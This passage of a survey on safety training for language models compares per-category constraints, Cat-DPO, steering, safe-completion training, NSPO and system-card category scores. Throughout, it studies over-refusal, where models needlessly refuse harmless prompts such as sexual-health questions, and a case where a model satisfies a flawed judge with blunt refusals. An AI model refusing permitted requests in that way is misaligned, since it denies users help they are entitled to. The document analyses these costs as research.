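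Wachi and colleagues proved an upper limit on these multipliers. For example, if some model beats every target by at least one point and its objective is 3 points below the best achievable, no multiplier in the ideal solution is above 3. If no model can meet a target, that target's multiplier rises forever. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, which has one safety constraint, avoids this by capping the multiplier at a fixed maximum.

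### Cat-DPO

Adjustable multipliers have also been used in DPO. The first methods handled a single constraint, as in the method of Liu, Zheng and Sun and in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, April 2026) gives each harm category its own safety requirement and derives from this a version of DPO with a separate safety margin for each category. The margin grows while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once the model catches up.

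SafeDPO, by contrast, uses the same margin for every unsafe response. Nguyen and colleagues showed that this margin changes how strongly a pair moves the model but not in which direction. If a category's margin enters the loss in the same way, pairs in a lagging category would keep the influence they lose under ordinary DPO as the model learns to rank them correctly.

Yang, Nian and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two base models. Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and it reduced the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst categories. This is the most direct evidence that separate targets can narrow category gaps. To find out whether Cat-DPO moves the Pareto frontier, researchers would have to train it and ordinary DPO at many KL penalties, as Tran and colleagues did for data cleaning.

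An adaptive margin has to track the answers a model generates, because progress on the training pairs can be misleading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but the answers it generated did not change at all. A margin tied to training accuracy would have relaxed at that point. This is an extreme case, because the data set was small and the model had a strong tendency to comply. However, tracking generated answers requires producing and judging them in every category during training, which Wachi and colleagues advised against even for a single λ.

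### What extra weight on one category costs

In the log-odds example from the discussion of the KL penalty, cutting β/λ from 0.1 to 0.025 fixed the weak category but also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. With separate targets, a developer can quadruple the weight on the weak category alone, which lowers its effective penalty to 0.025 and leaves the penalty for everything else at 0.1.

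| Prompt | Refused with 0.1 for all | Refused with 0.025 for all | Refused with 0.025 for the weak category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered harm category | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Weak harm category | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless, unrelated to the weak category | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Harmless, similar to the weak category | 3% | 12% | up to 12% |

The last row is uncertain because the model has to infer the category from the prompt. If the weak category is adult content, a question about sexual health may look much like the prompts that now carry extra weight. Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them, which suggests that the model would refuse some of these questions too.

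Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless requests in the earlier million-request example resemble the weak category. Lowering the penalty for that category alone prevents as many unsafe answers as lowering it for all prompts, but it adds at most about 1,800 needless refusals instead of about 90,000. People with harmless questions about sex could still be refused as often as if the penalty were lowered for all prompts. These refusals would barely change the average over-refusal rate, so developers need to test harmless prompts from the same topic.

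Training could also protect those prompts directly. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts in reinforcement learning. A reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. Safety takes priority on harmful prompts, while the reward on harmless prompts is based on the lowest score, so high safety can't make up for low usefulness. For example, a needless refusal with scores of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9 has an average of 0.67 but a minimum of 0.1. The method also applies its KL penalty only to harmless prompts, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on them without limiting changes on harmful prompts. This would help with sexual-health questions only if the training data included such questions and marked them as harmless.

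### Training on the worst category

Another way to favour weak categories is to minimize the loss of whichever one is worst. This is group distributionally robust optimization. If L_k is the average loss in category k, training looks for the model that achieves

the minimum over models of the maximum over q of (q_1 · L_1 + … + q_K · L_K),

where the weights q_k are never negative and add up to one. The maximum puts all the weight on the category with the highest loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this objective for reasoning problems grouped by difficulty.

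Concentrating on the worst group often harms the average. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which deals with groups of people who have different preferences, therefore blends the two goals:

(1 − χ) · average DPO loss over groups + χ · DPO loss of the worst group.

With three equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, each group gets a weight of one-sixth, and the worst group gets an additional one-half. Its total of two-thirds is four times the weight of either other group, the same ratio as in the log-odds example. With 16 groups, χ = 0.5 would give a ratio of 17, and χ would have to be about 0.16 to keep the ratio at four.

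Unlike a constraint, worst-group training sets no level at which a category counts as safe enough. It also focuses on the category with the highest loss, which may have causes other than poor safety. If 10% of a category's labels are wrong and the errors are unpredictable, its DPO loss can't fall below about 0.33, compared with about 0.10 if 2% are wrong. Worst-group training would keep concentrating on the noisier category long after the model had learned all it could there.

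*TPO* (2026) extends robust preference training to unfamiliar users and settings. All three methods were designed for groups other than harm categories, so although they could be used to try to narrow gaps between harm categories, there is no evidence from them that this would work.

### Prompts with several harms

Harm categories overlap, as Ji and colleagues found in their taxonomy. A single request can involve both fraud and a privacy violation, and training aimed at one may not affect the other.

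In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it processes a prompt and needs no retraining. For each of seven harm categories, they averaged the activations for safe examples and, separately, for unsafe ones. Their method, CAM-Steer, compares a new prompt's activations with these averages to get a risk score for each category. It then combines the seven directions from unsafe to safe, weighted by the risk scores, and rotates the activations towards the result, with a larger rotation when the risk is higher.

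The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B handled safely, according to GPT-4.1 mini. Each category had 200 prompts.

| Method | Self-harm (%) | Sexual content (%) | Violence (%) | Mean of 7 categories (%) | Best-to-worst gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5 | 88.5 | 60.5 | 72.4 | 28.0 |
| SafeSteer | 89.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 19.5 |
| K-Steering | 70.0 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 15.0 |
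| CAM-Steer | 97.0 | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 10.5 |

K-Steering raised the mean safety score and almost halved the gap between categories, but its score on self-harm fell by 16.5 points. A better overall score and a smaller gap, like those reported for Cat-DPO, can therefore occur alongside a serious loss of safety in one category. SafeSteer's score on sexual content fell by 13 points even though Wang, Huang and colleagues gave it the correct category for every prompt.

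They also tested Qwen3-8B on prompts that each combined two to five harms. CAM-Steer raised the share that the model handled safely from 83.3% to 88.9%, while four of the nine other steering methods lowered it. When one request involved both suicide and a firearm, two of the other methods led the model to offer crisis support and then give dangerous information about the weapon.

Much of CAM-Steer's benefit didn't depend on categories. On Llama, a version with one general direction reached 87.9%, and using seven directions added 4.8 points. CAM-Steer also recognized categories imperfectly. Depending on the category, it gave a prompt containing the harm a higher risk score than one without it in 74% to 86% of comparisons.

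When each harm category has its own constraint in training, a prompt with two harms can count towards both, and the two multipliers add up on that prompt. If one multiplier is enough to keep both categories above their targets, the other falls, so overlap should not cause a permanent double penalty.

### Wrong verdicts and small samples

A multiplier responds to measured safety, so the judge's mistakes affect it. In the earlier example, the judge flags 30% of safe answers on adult content, so a perfectly safe model would score only 70%. If the target is 95%, the multiplier keeps rising, and the model may eventually satisfy the judge by giving only blunt refusals. Capping the multiplier limits the damage, but it is better to run the judge on answers that people have confirmed as safe and set the target no higher than the score those answers get.

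Wrong training labels cause a similar problem. CompassDPO, from Liu, Yang and colleagues, limits the influence of pairs with unusually high losses because their labels may be wrong. A growing category margin instead increases the influence of every pair in a lagging category, including mislabelled ones. Developers should therefore check a category's labels before they let its margin grow.

The measured safety rate is noisier for rare categories. Adult content made up about 4.5% of the prompts in Tran and colleagues' evaluation. At that share, a training batch of 256 prompts would contain about 12 adult-content prompts. If the model answers 90% of such prompts safely, the measured rate has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, and the multiplier will move up and down largely by chance. Pooling 20 batches cuts the margin to about 4 points but delays the multiplier's response to real changes.

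Some methods build this uncertainty into the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the requirement on average cost with one that must hold with high confidence. If applied to each category, this rule would be strictest where data are scarce. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of answers are safe takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are safe, so a category with only 12 prompts in a batch could never pass. The multiplier would keep rising, and the model would refuse more prompts in the rare category than it needs to. Drawing the same number of test prompts from every category avoids this with little extra work.

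### Harms without a category

A harm missing from the taxonomy has no target, so no multiplier rises when the model handles it badly. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) describes a method for adapting a model to any chosen subset of safety policies. Its evaluation masks some policies, on the expectation that safety may then fall in the categories they cover. A developer can keep an overall safety constraint alongside the separate ones, which would push the model somewhat toward handling unlisted harms safely. Refusals may also transfer to unlisted harms, as they did to a minority group left out of training in Brito and colleagues' experiment.

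Averaging can hide weaknesses within a category too. A model could meet a target for hate speech while protecting some groups poorly, if it protects others very well. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer prompts in each.

Peng and colleagues penalize unsafe answers on every prompt without using harm categories, and safe answers to other prompts can't offset the penalty. Their method therefore covers any harm that occurs in the training prompts and that the cost model recognizes. But answers that the cost model wrongly marks as unsafe receive the same penalty, which could push the language model towards needless refusals.

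## Whether safety and helpfulness can improve together

Separate targets let a developer decide which harm categories get more safety training, but they don't show whether a model can become safer overall without becoming less helpful. Two studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite results on this question. One trained four models in many different ways and found that safety rose as helpfulness fell. The other audited 21 published models and found almost no relationship between needless refusals and unsafe answers.

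### One recipe at many settings

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a patient records system. It tests them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

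A judge model gives each attempt a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 3. The table shows typical scores.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing information and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information with the tools, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

An agent can therefore get the maximum score for both safety and helpfulness. Plaut collected attempts from 27 models and formed preference pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He then used DPO to train four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on the average of the two scores. With two values of β, this gave 40 combinations. Plaut tested each on tasks left out of its training,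 using a different judge from the one that scored its training data.

Across these combinations, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77, a correlation of about −0.88). Training on both scores at once only produced another point on the line, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both. That dataset was much smaller than the others, so a lack of examples may explain this result.

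Plaut also measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

For example, if the scores are 1.5 after helpfulness training only, 2.5 after safety training only and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 84%. The measured persistence was also 84% on average for both values of β. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

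The 84% is surprising because earlier studies of chat models found that further training easily erodes safety. But it may be due more to the strength of the safety data than to the durability of safety training. Both training orders produced models near the safe end of the line, and in the theory behind SACPO, the order doesn't affect the ideal model. If the safety pairs had a stronger effect than the helpfulness pairs, the model would end up near the safe end in either order. Plaut has also not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general.

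### Many recipes, one model each

Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance when comparing finished models from different developers. In both studies, a clearly negative correlation would indicate a trade-off. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both measures. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, was high on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

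The findings are compatible because the two studies vary different things. Plaut kept the training method fixed and changed its goal, order and strength. The models in the audit also differ in their pretraining, size, safety data and training method, and some of these recipes are better than others. Suppose recipe A can produce models with (safety, helpfulness) scores of (70, 90), (80, 80) or (90, 70), while recipe B can produce (50, 70), (60, 60) or (70, 50). Under either recipe, a safer model is always less helpful. But if one developer uses A, another uses B, and each releases its middle model, A's will be both safer and more helpful than B's.

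In Plaut's data, safety and helpfulness also tend to rise together across published models but move in opposite directions across training settings, even on the same test. One judge scored 28 models and model variants, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2, before any of Plaut's training. The correlation between their safety and helpfulness scores is about 0.39. For instance, GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.39 and 2.25.

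Newer versions of a model can also improve on one measure without a clear loss on the other. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, while over-refusal stayed at about 0.8%. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell from 11.12% to 3.67%, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 0.46%, a change well within the margin of error.

The studies also measure different things. Plaut scores each attempt for both safety and helpfulness, so a refusal raises the safety score and lowers the helpfulness score. Al Hasan and Biswas use separate harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that can tell the two apart does well on both measures. Over-refusal captures only part of helpfulness, because a model that never refuses a harmless prompt could still answer badly.

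The near-zero correlation in the audit depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Leaving it out of the published OR-Bench scores changes the correlation from about −0.02 to −0.38. The 95% interval for the remaining 21 models is roughly −0.70 to +0.06, so a moderate trade-off across developers is possible.

Disagreement between judges adds to the uncertainty. The two judge models in the audit agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but only loosely on harmful compliance, at 0.356. If that disagreement is random, it would make any measured correlation about 40% weaker than the true one. One of the researchers checked 50 cases where the judges disagreed and reported siding with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These figures can't both be right, since the researcher could side with at most one judge in each case.

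Neither study shows that the trade-off within a recipe is unavoidable, and the fine-tuning theorem from Chen and colleagues sets only upper limits on it. Several newer methods try to change the recipe.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework material from 25 metres away. o3 gave full specifications when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

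Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns by imitation to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering something else of use. In an invented example, a detailed answer to the ignition request has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 earns 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to licensed training and the manufacturer's data sheet might earn 0.6.

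Each response gets its own reward, so safe answers on fraud can't compensate for unsafe ones on adult content, as they can under an averaged constraint. But multiplying helpfulness by safety can still give a mildly unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.5, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.3 gets only 0.3. This could weaken safety in categories where safe answers can't be very helpful, such as requests for explicit stories.

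OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether they were trained on refusals or safe completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times. A reasoning model graded each answer for safety and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The table compares the model trained on safe completions with the other model in each pair.

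| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking and o3: safety | GPT-5 Thinking and o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Higher |

The controlled pair provides the better evidence about the method, and it shows a gain in both safety and helpfulness only for dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear and the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, partly because of how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal gets 1 point, one with safety advice gets 2, and one with suitable alternatives can get 3. The helpfulness gain was small on benign prompts, where needless refusals do the most damage.

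Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

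OpenAI reports results by harm category, but only for four broad ones (illicit behaviour, hate, sensitive information and erotic content). In the controlled pair, the notable safety gains were on dual-use illicit prompts and malicious hate prompts. Safety fell slightly on malicious illicit prompts, though OpenAI suggests the added failures were probably of low severity.

For erotic content, the clear improvement was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that safe-completion training closed a gap in that category. The "illicit" category covers everything from shoplifting to biological weapons, so it could hide gaps between the topics within it. The controlled pair has only one model per method, so OpenAI can't compare whole trade-off curves.

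### Keeping safety updates away from other abilities

Another approach restricts how safety training can change the network. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, December 2025) introduces NSPO, which allows only weight changes that leave the network's responses to general tasks nearly unchanged.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that a layer receives during general tasks. Its outputs are then WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ and ΔK = 0, the outputs stay the same:

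(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK.

The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space in the method's name. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and mathematics prompts produce the input (1, 0) while harmful prompts produce (1, 1). If ordinary safety training raised the two weights by 1 and 2, the output would rise by 3 on harmful prompts but also by 1 on mathematics prompts. NSPO would remove the change to the first weight, so the output would rise by 2 on harmful prompts and stay the same on mathematics prompts.

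To apply this to a real model, Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and coding examples through it. They then kept only the part of each safety update that lay in directions these examples hardly used. The updates came from reinforcement learning on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with Llama Guard 4 judging the answers.

They also proved that the restricted update never points away from the safety goal, so a small enough step shouldn't make the model less safe. But the theorem doesn't guarantee much progress, because the restriction removes most or all of the update if safety training needs the same directions as general tasks.

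The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the AlpacaEval win rate here is against Alpaca-7B. The BFPO method combines safety and helpfulness labels in one loss.

| Training | Harmful compliance, HarmBench (%) | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench (%) | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
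| Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| Dual-objective method of Zhao and colleagues | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

NSPO made Qwen much safer with almost no loss on mathematics or ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues' method made it about as safe but lowered its GSM8K score by 24 points. For Llama 3 8B, NSPO reduced harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 34.2% to 16.8%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell by about 3 points. Safe RLHF and DPO made Qwen less safe on HarmBench than it was without training, which suggests that their settings suited Qwen badly and that the comparison may overstate NSPO's advantage.

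NSPO has no KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues argue would pull the model back towards an unsafe reference model. In their experiments, the same reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or NSPO's restriction produced a safe model with weaker general abilities. Adding a KL penalty preserved those abilities but made the model much less safe, while NSPO did well on both. However, they compared NSPO with only one strength of KL penalty, which they give as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Testing several strengths would show whether NSPO beats the best KL penalty or only a poorly chosen one.

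According to Niu and colleagues, NSPO's settings bring back a trade-off, because protecting more directions preserves general abilities better but leaves less room for safety training. The effect is small in their detailed results. When they made the threshold for protecting a direction 100 times lower, harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 21.1% to 23.0%, and general knowledge scores hardly changed.

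They do not report over-refusal rates. The high AlpacaEval win rate makes frequent refusals of ordinary requests unlikely, but the model might still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The protected examples covered only common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, not harmless questions about sensitive topics such as sexual health. A developer could add such questions to the protected set. But Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes push the weights in similar directions, so protecting the harmless prompts would also block some of the safety training on the harmful ones.

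They also don't report results by harm category, although SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten prompts in each. A harmful compliance rate of 19.5% is about 86 of the 440 prompts. Those failures could be spread evenly, at about two per category, or they could include every prompt in eight categories and most of a ninth. The method doesn't distinguish between categories, so it wouldn't direct more training to a weak one.

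### Training on reasons

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, start from the idea that models often refuse without working out why a request is harmful. They identified the parts of three Llama chat models that contribute most to reasoning and switched them off. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but the share of safe responses fell only from 100% to 99.6%. The test prompts were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so reasoning may still help in harder cases.

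The method first uses GPT-4o to write reasoning for 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tunes base models to reason before answering. For a harmful request, the reasoning explains what is harmful and why the model should decline.

The fine-tuned models sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly and gave a safe one. These mismatches made up about 15% of failures. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit, so it can't target the faulty part. Hu and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning and the final answer separately for harmfulness and gave each part its own DPO loss, with weights

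weight on reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer), and weight on answer = d_answer / (d_reasoning + d_answer),

where each d is the difference in harmfulness between the two responses in a pair. Suppose the responses differ by 0.1 in the harmfulness of their reasoning and by 0.8 in that of their answers. The reasoning then gets 11% of the weight and the answer 89%.

The table shows the average rate of harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench's original prompts and 20 kinds of disguised versions of them. MMLU, a general knowledge test, is the measure of usefulness.

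| Training | Llama 2 7B: harmful compliance (%) | Llama 2 7B: MMLU (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU (%) | Mistral 7B: harmful compliance (%) | Mistral 7B: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 26.0 | 43.8 | 9.2 | 60.5 | 30.2 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.6 | 44.1 | 5.4 | 58.9 | 6.6 | 55.4 |
| Standard DPO | 9.1 | 41.5 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 3.8 | 41.5 |
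| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 3.4 | 45.2 | 0.8 | 58.3 | 0.9 | 54.7 |

Adding reasoning to the fine-tuning data accounts for most of the safety gain in Llama 2 and Mistral, without lowering their MMLU scores. The extra benefit of the weights is harder to judge because the standard DPO models in the table started from fine-tuning without reasoning and used different preference data. Hu and colleagues also ran both versions of DPO on the same data with Llama 3.1 8B, and the weighted version did better on both safety and MMLU. The large MMLU gain over DPO for Mistral is doubtful because the published DPO score and its standard deviation are identical to those for Llama 2, which looks like a copying error.

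Alignment-Weighted DPO also improved the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained for safety. Harmful compliance fell from 7.2% to 2.9%, and the MMLU score rose from 63.3% to 65.3%. STAIR, an earlier method with three rounds of training on reasoning, did better on both measures, with 1.3% harmful compliance and 71.3% on MMLU. But Alignment-Weighted DPO needs only one round, so it takes less compute.

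The method still involves a trade-off between its own settings. With Llama 3.2 3B, a tenfold increase in the learning rate cut harmful compliance from 6.7% to 0.6% but lowered MMLU from 51.8% to 48.5%. Another fivefold increase made both worse, raising harmful compliance to 6.9% and lowering MMLU to 26.1%. This fits the explanation for the two studies of trade-offs. A better recipe can improve on an older one and still require a choice between its own settings.

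MMLU scores are weak evidence about over-refusal because the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Hu and colleagues built their preference pairs using only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. The model could have learned to find reasons to decline those harmless prompts too. Testing the model on XSTest or OR-Bench would show whether it did.

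Hu and colleagues group their SORRY-Bench results by prompt style, such as slang, persuasion or encryption, rather than by harm category. On the original prompts, the trained Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 8 of 440 (1.8%). Each category has ten prompts, so the model could have failed on most of the prompts in at most one category. The trained Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 37 (8.4%), so it could have failed on most of the prompts in several categories.

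### Three conditions that no method met

Better scores also don't show how a model produces its refusals. In 2026, researchers compared how models refuse after three types of training: imitation of example answers, imitation with added reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. They applied each method to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, using matched data. They then changed the activations of individual model components to see which ones affected refusals.

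They judged the methods against three conditions:

- Refusals should not depend on just a few parts of the network.
- Making the model safer should not reduce its general abilities.
- Small, local edits should be enough to correct its safety behaviour.

None of the three methods met all the criteria. Plain imitation required the fewest resources, but it often concentrated refusals in a few parts of the model, and the resulting Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable to harmful requests disguised as role play or in similar ways. ORPO performed best on refusals, but it spread them so widely across the model that local edits could not correct them. Imitation with reasoning allowed partial correction but made answers longer.

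How separate safety was from general abilities depended heavily on the model. Pushing Gemma's activations towards refusal barely changed its MMLU accuracy. In Llama, the same kind of push reduced accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 28.5–35.5% to 4% or less for every training method the researchers used.

The comparison doesn't prove that the three conditions are incompatible. It covers only three methods, on models of about the same size, and it tests the second condition mainly by changing activations, which is cruder than retraining. It leaves out safe-completion training, NSPO and Alignment-Weighted DPO. The researchers sorted their safety results by type of disguise, not by harm category, so it is unknown whether refusals rely on fewer parts of the network in weak harm categories.

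## Category gaps in deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small models with published weights. Companies reveal much less about how they train the models most people use, but some publish safety scores by harm category in system cards, which accompany a release and describe its tests and safeguards. A card often covers several versions of a model, so readers can compare the scores in one category across releases.

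### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI takes most of its category scores from Production Benchmarks, a test set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. The safety score is the share of answers that a grading model marks as complying with OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card (August 2026) explains how to read these scores. OpenAI's models were already close to the maximum on older tests, so it built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary answers are unsafe. OpenAI also runs the tests without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block a harmful answer before the user sees it, so users may see fewer unsafe answers than the scores suggest.

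Only scores in the same table show how models differ, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and prompts over time. It warns against comparing scores from different cards. For sexual content involving minors, GPT-5 scored 95.9% in an October 2025 card, and the later GPT-5.3 Instant scored 87.2% in the August 2026 card. The drop of almost nine points may not reflect a difference between the models.

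### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August 15 version in 13 categories. The table shows eight of them.

| Category | August 15 (%) | October 3 (%) | Change (points) |
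|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health* | 27.3 | 92.6 | +65.3 |
| Emotional reliance* | 50.7 | 97.6 | +46.9 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 78.5 | 91.0 | +12.5 |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 | +8.5 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 72.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3 | 70.6 | +5.3 |
| Threatening hate | 78.0 | 79.1 | +1.1 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 | −0.8 |
| Mean of all 13 categories | 74.6 | 87.8 | +13.2 |

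The asterisks mark tests that OpenAI created for the update, after the August model came out, and then ran on that older model. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

These two categories account for about two-thirds of the rise in the mean. Part of their improvement could come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 10% of all mental health prompts, but mostly to different ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, that model would score close to 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally safe. If OpenAI built the new tests mainly around the August model's failures, almost any other model would have scored higher.

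The improvement is probably still real. OpenAI estimates that the update cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Unsafe answers on the two new tests fell further, by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance.

The mean score across the 11 older categories rose by 5.4 points. The update fixed the problems it targeted, but threatening harassment remained the weakest of these categories, about 16 points below their mean both before and after. The model's weakest category overall, mental health, did not appear in its scores until OpenAI wrote a test for it.

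The small drop in extremism means little, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error. The addendum also has no measure of over-refusal. Its only check on usefulness is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Accuracy on that test fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%.

### From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. The August card gives scores for all five versions on the same tests.

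| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (%) | May update (%) | June update (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
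| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Mean of the 8 categories | 86.4 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |

The May update improved the weakest categories most. Gore and the two kinds of sexual content had the lowest scores in GPT-5.5 Instant and accounted for about four-fifths of the rise in the mean. No category got worse. The category gap for gore fell from 26 points to 14.5.

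The mean did not change in June, but the self-harm category rose by 6.2 points and gore by 3, while sexual content involving minors fell by 5.2 and hate by 3.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol then lost about half of the improvement on sexual content made since the original GPT-5.5 Instant. Its share of unsafe answers in that category was 8.6%, almost triple the June update's 3.0%. The score for gore fell by 6.2 points, and the category gap grew from 11.5 points to about 16.

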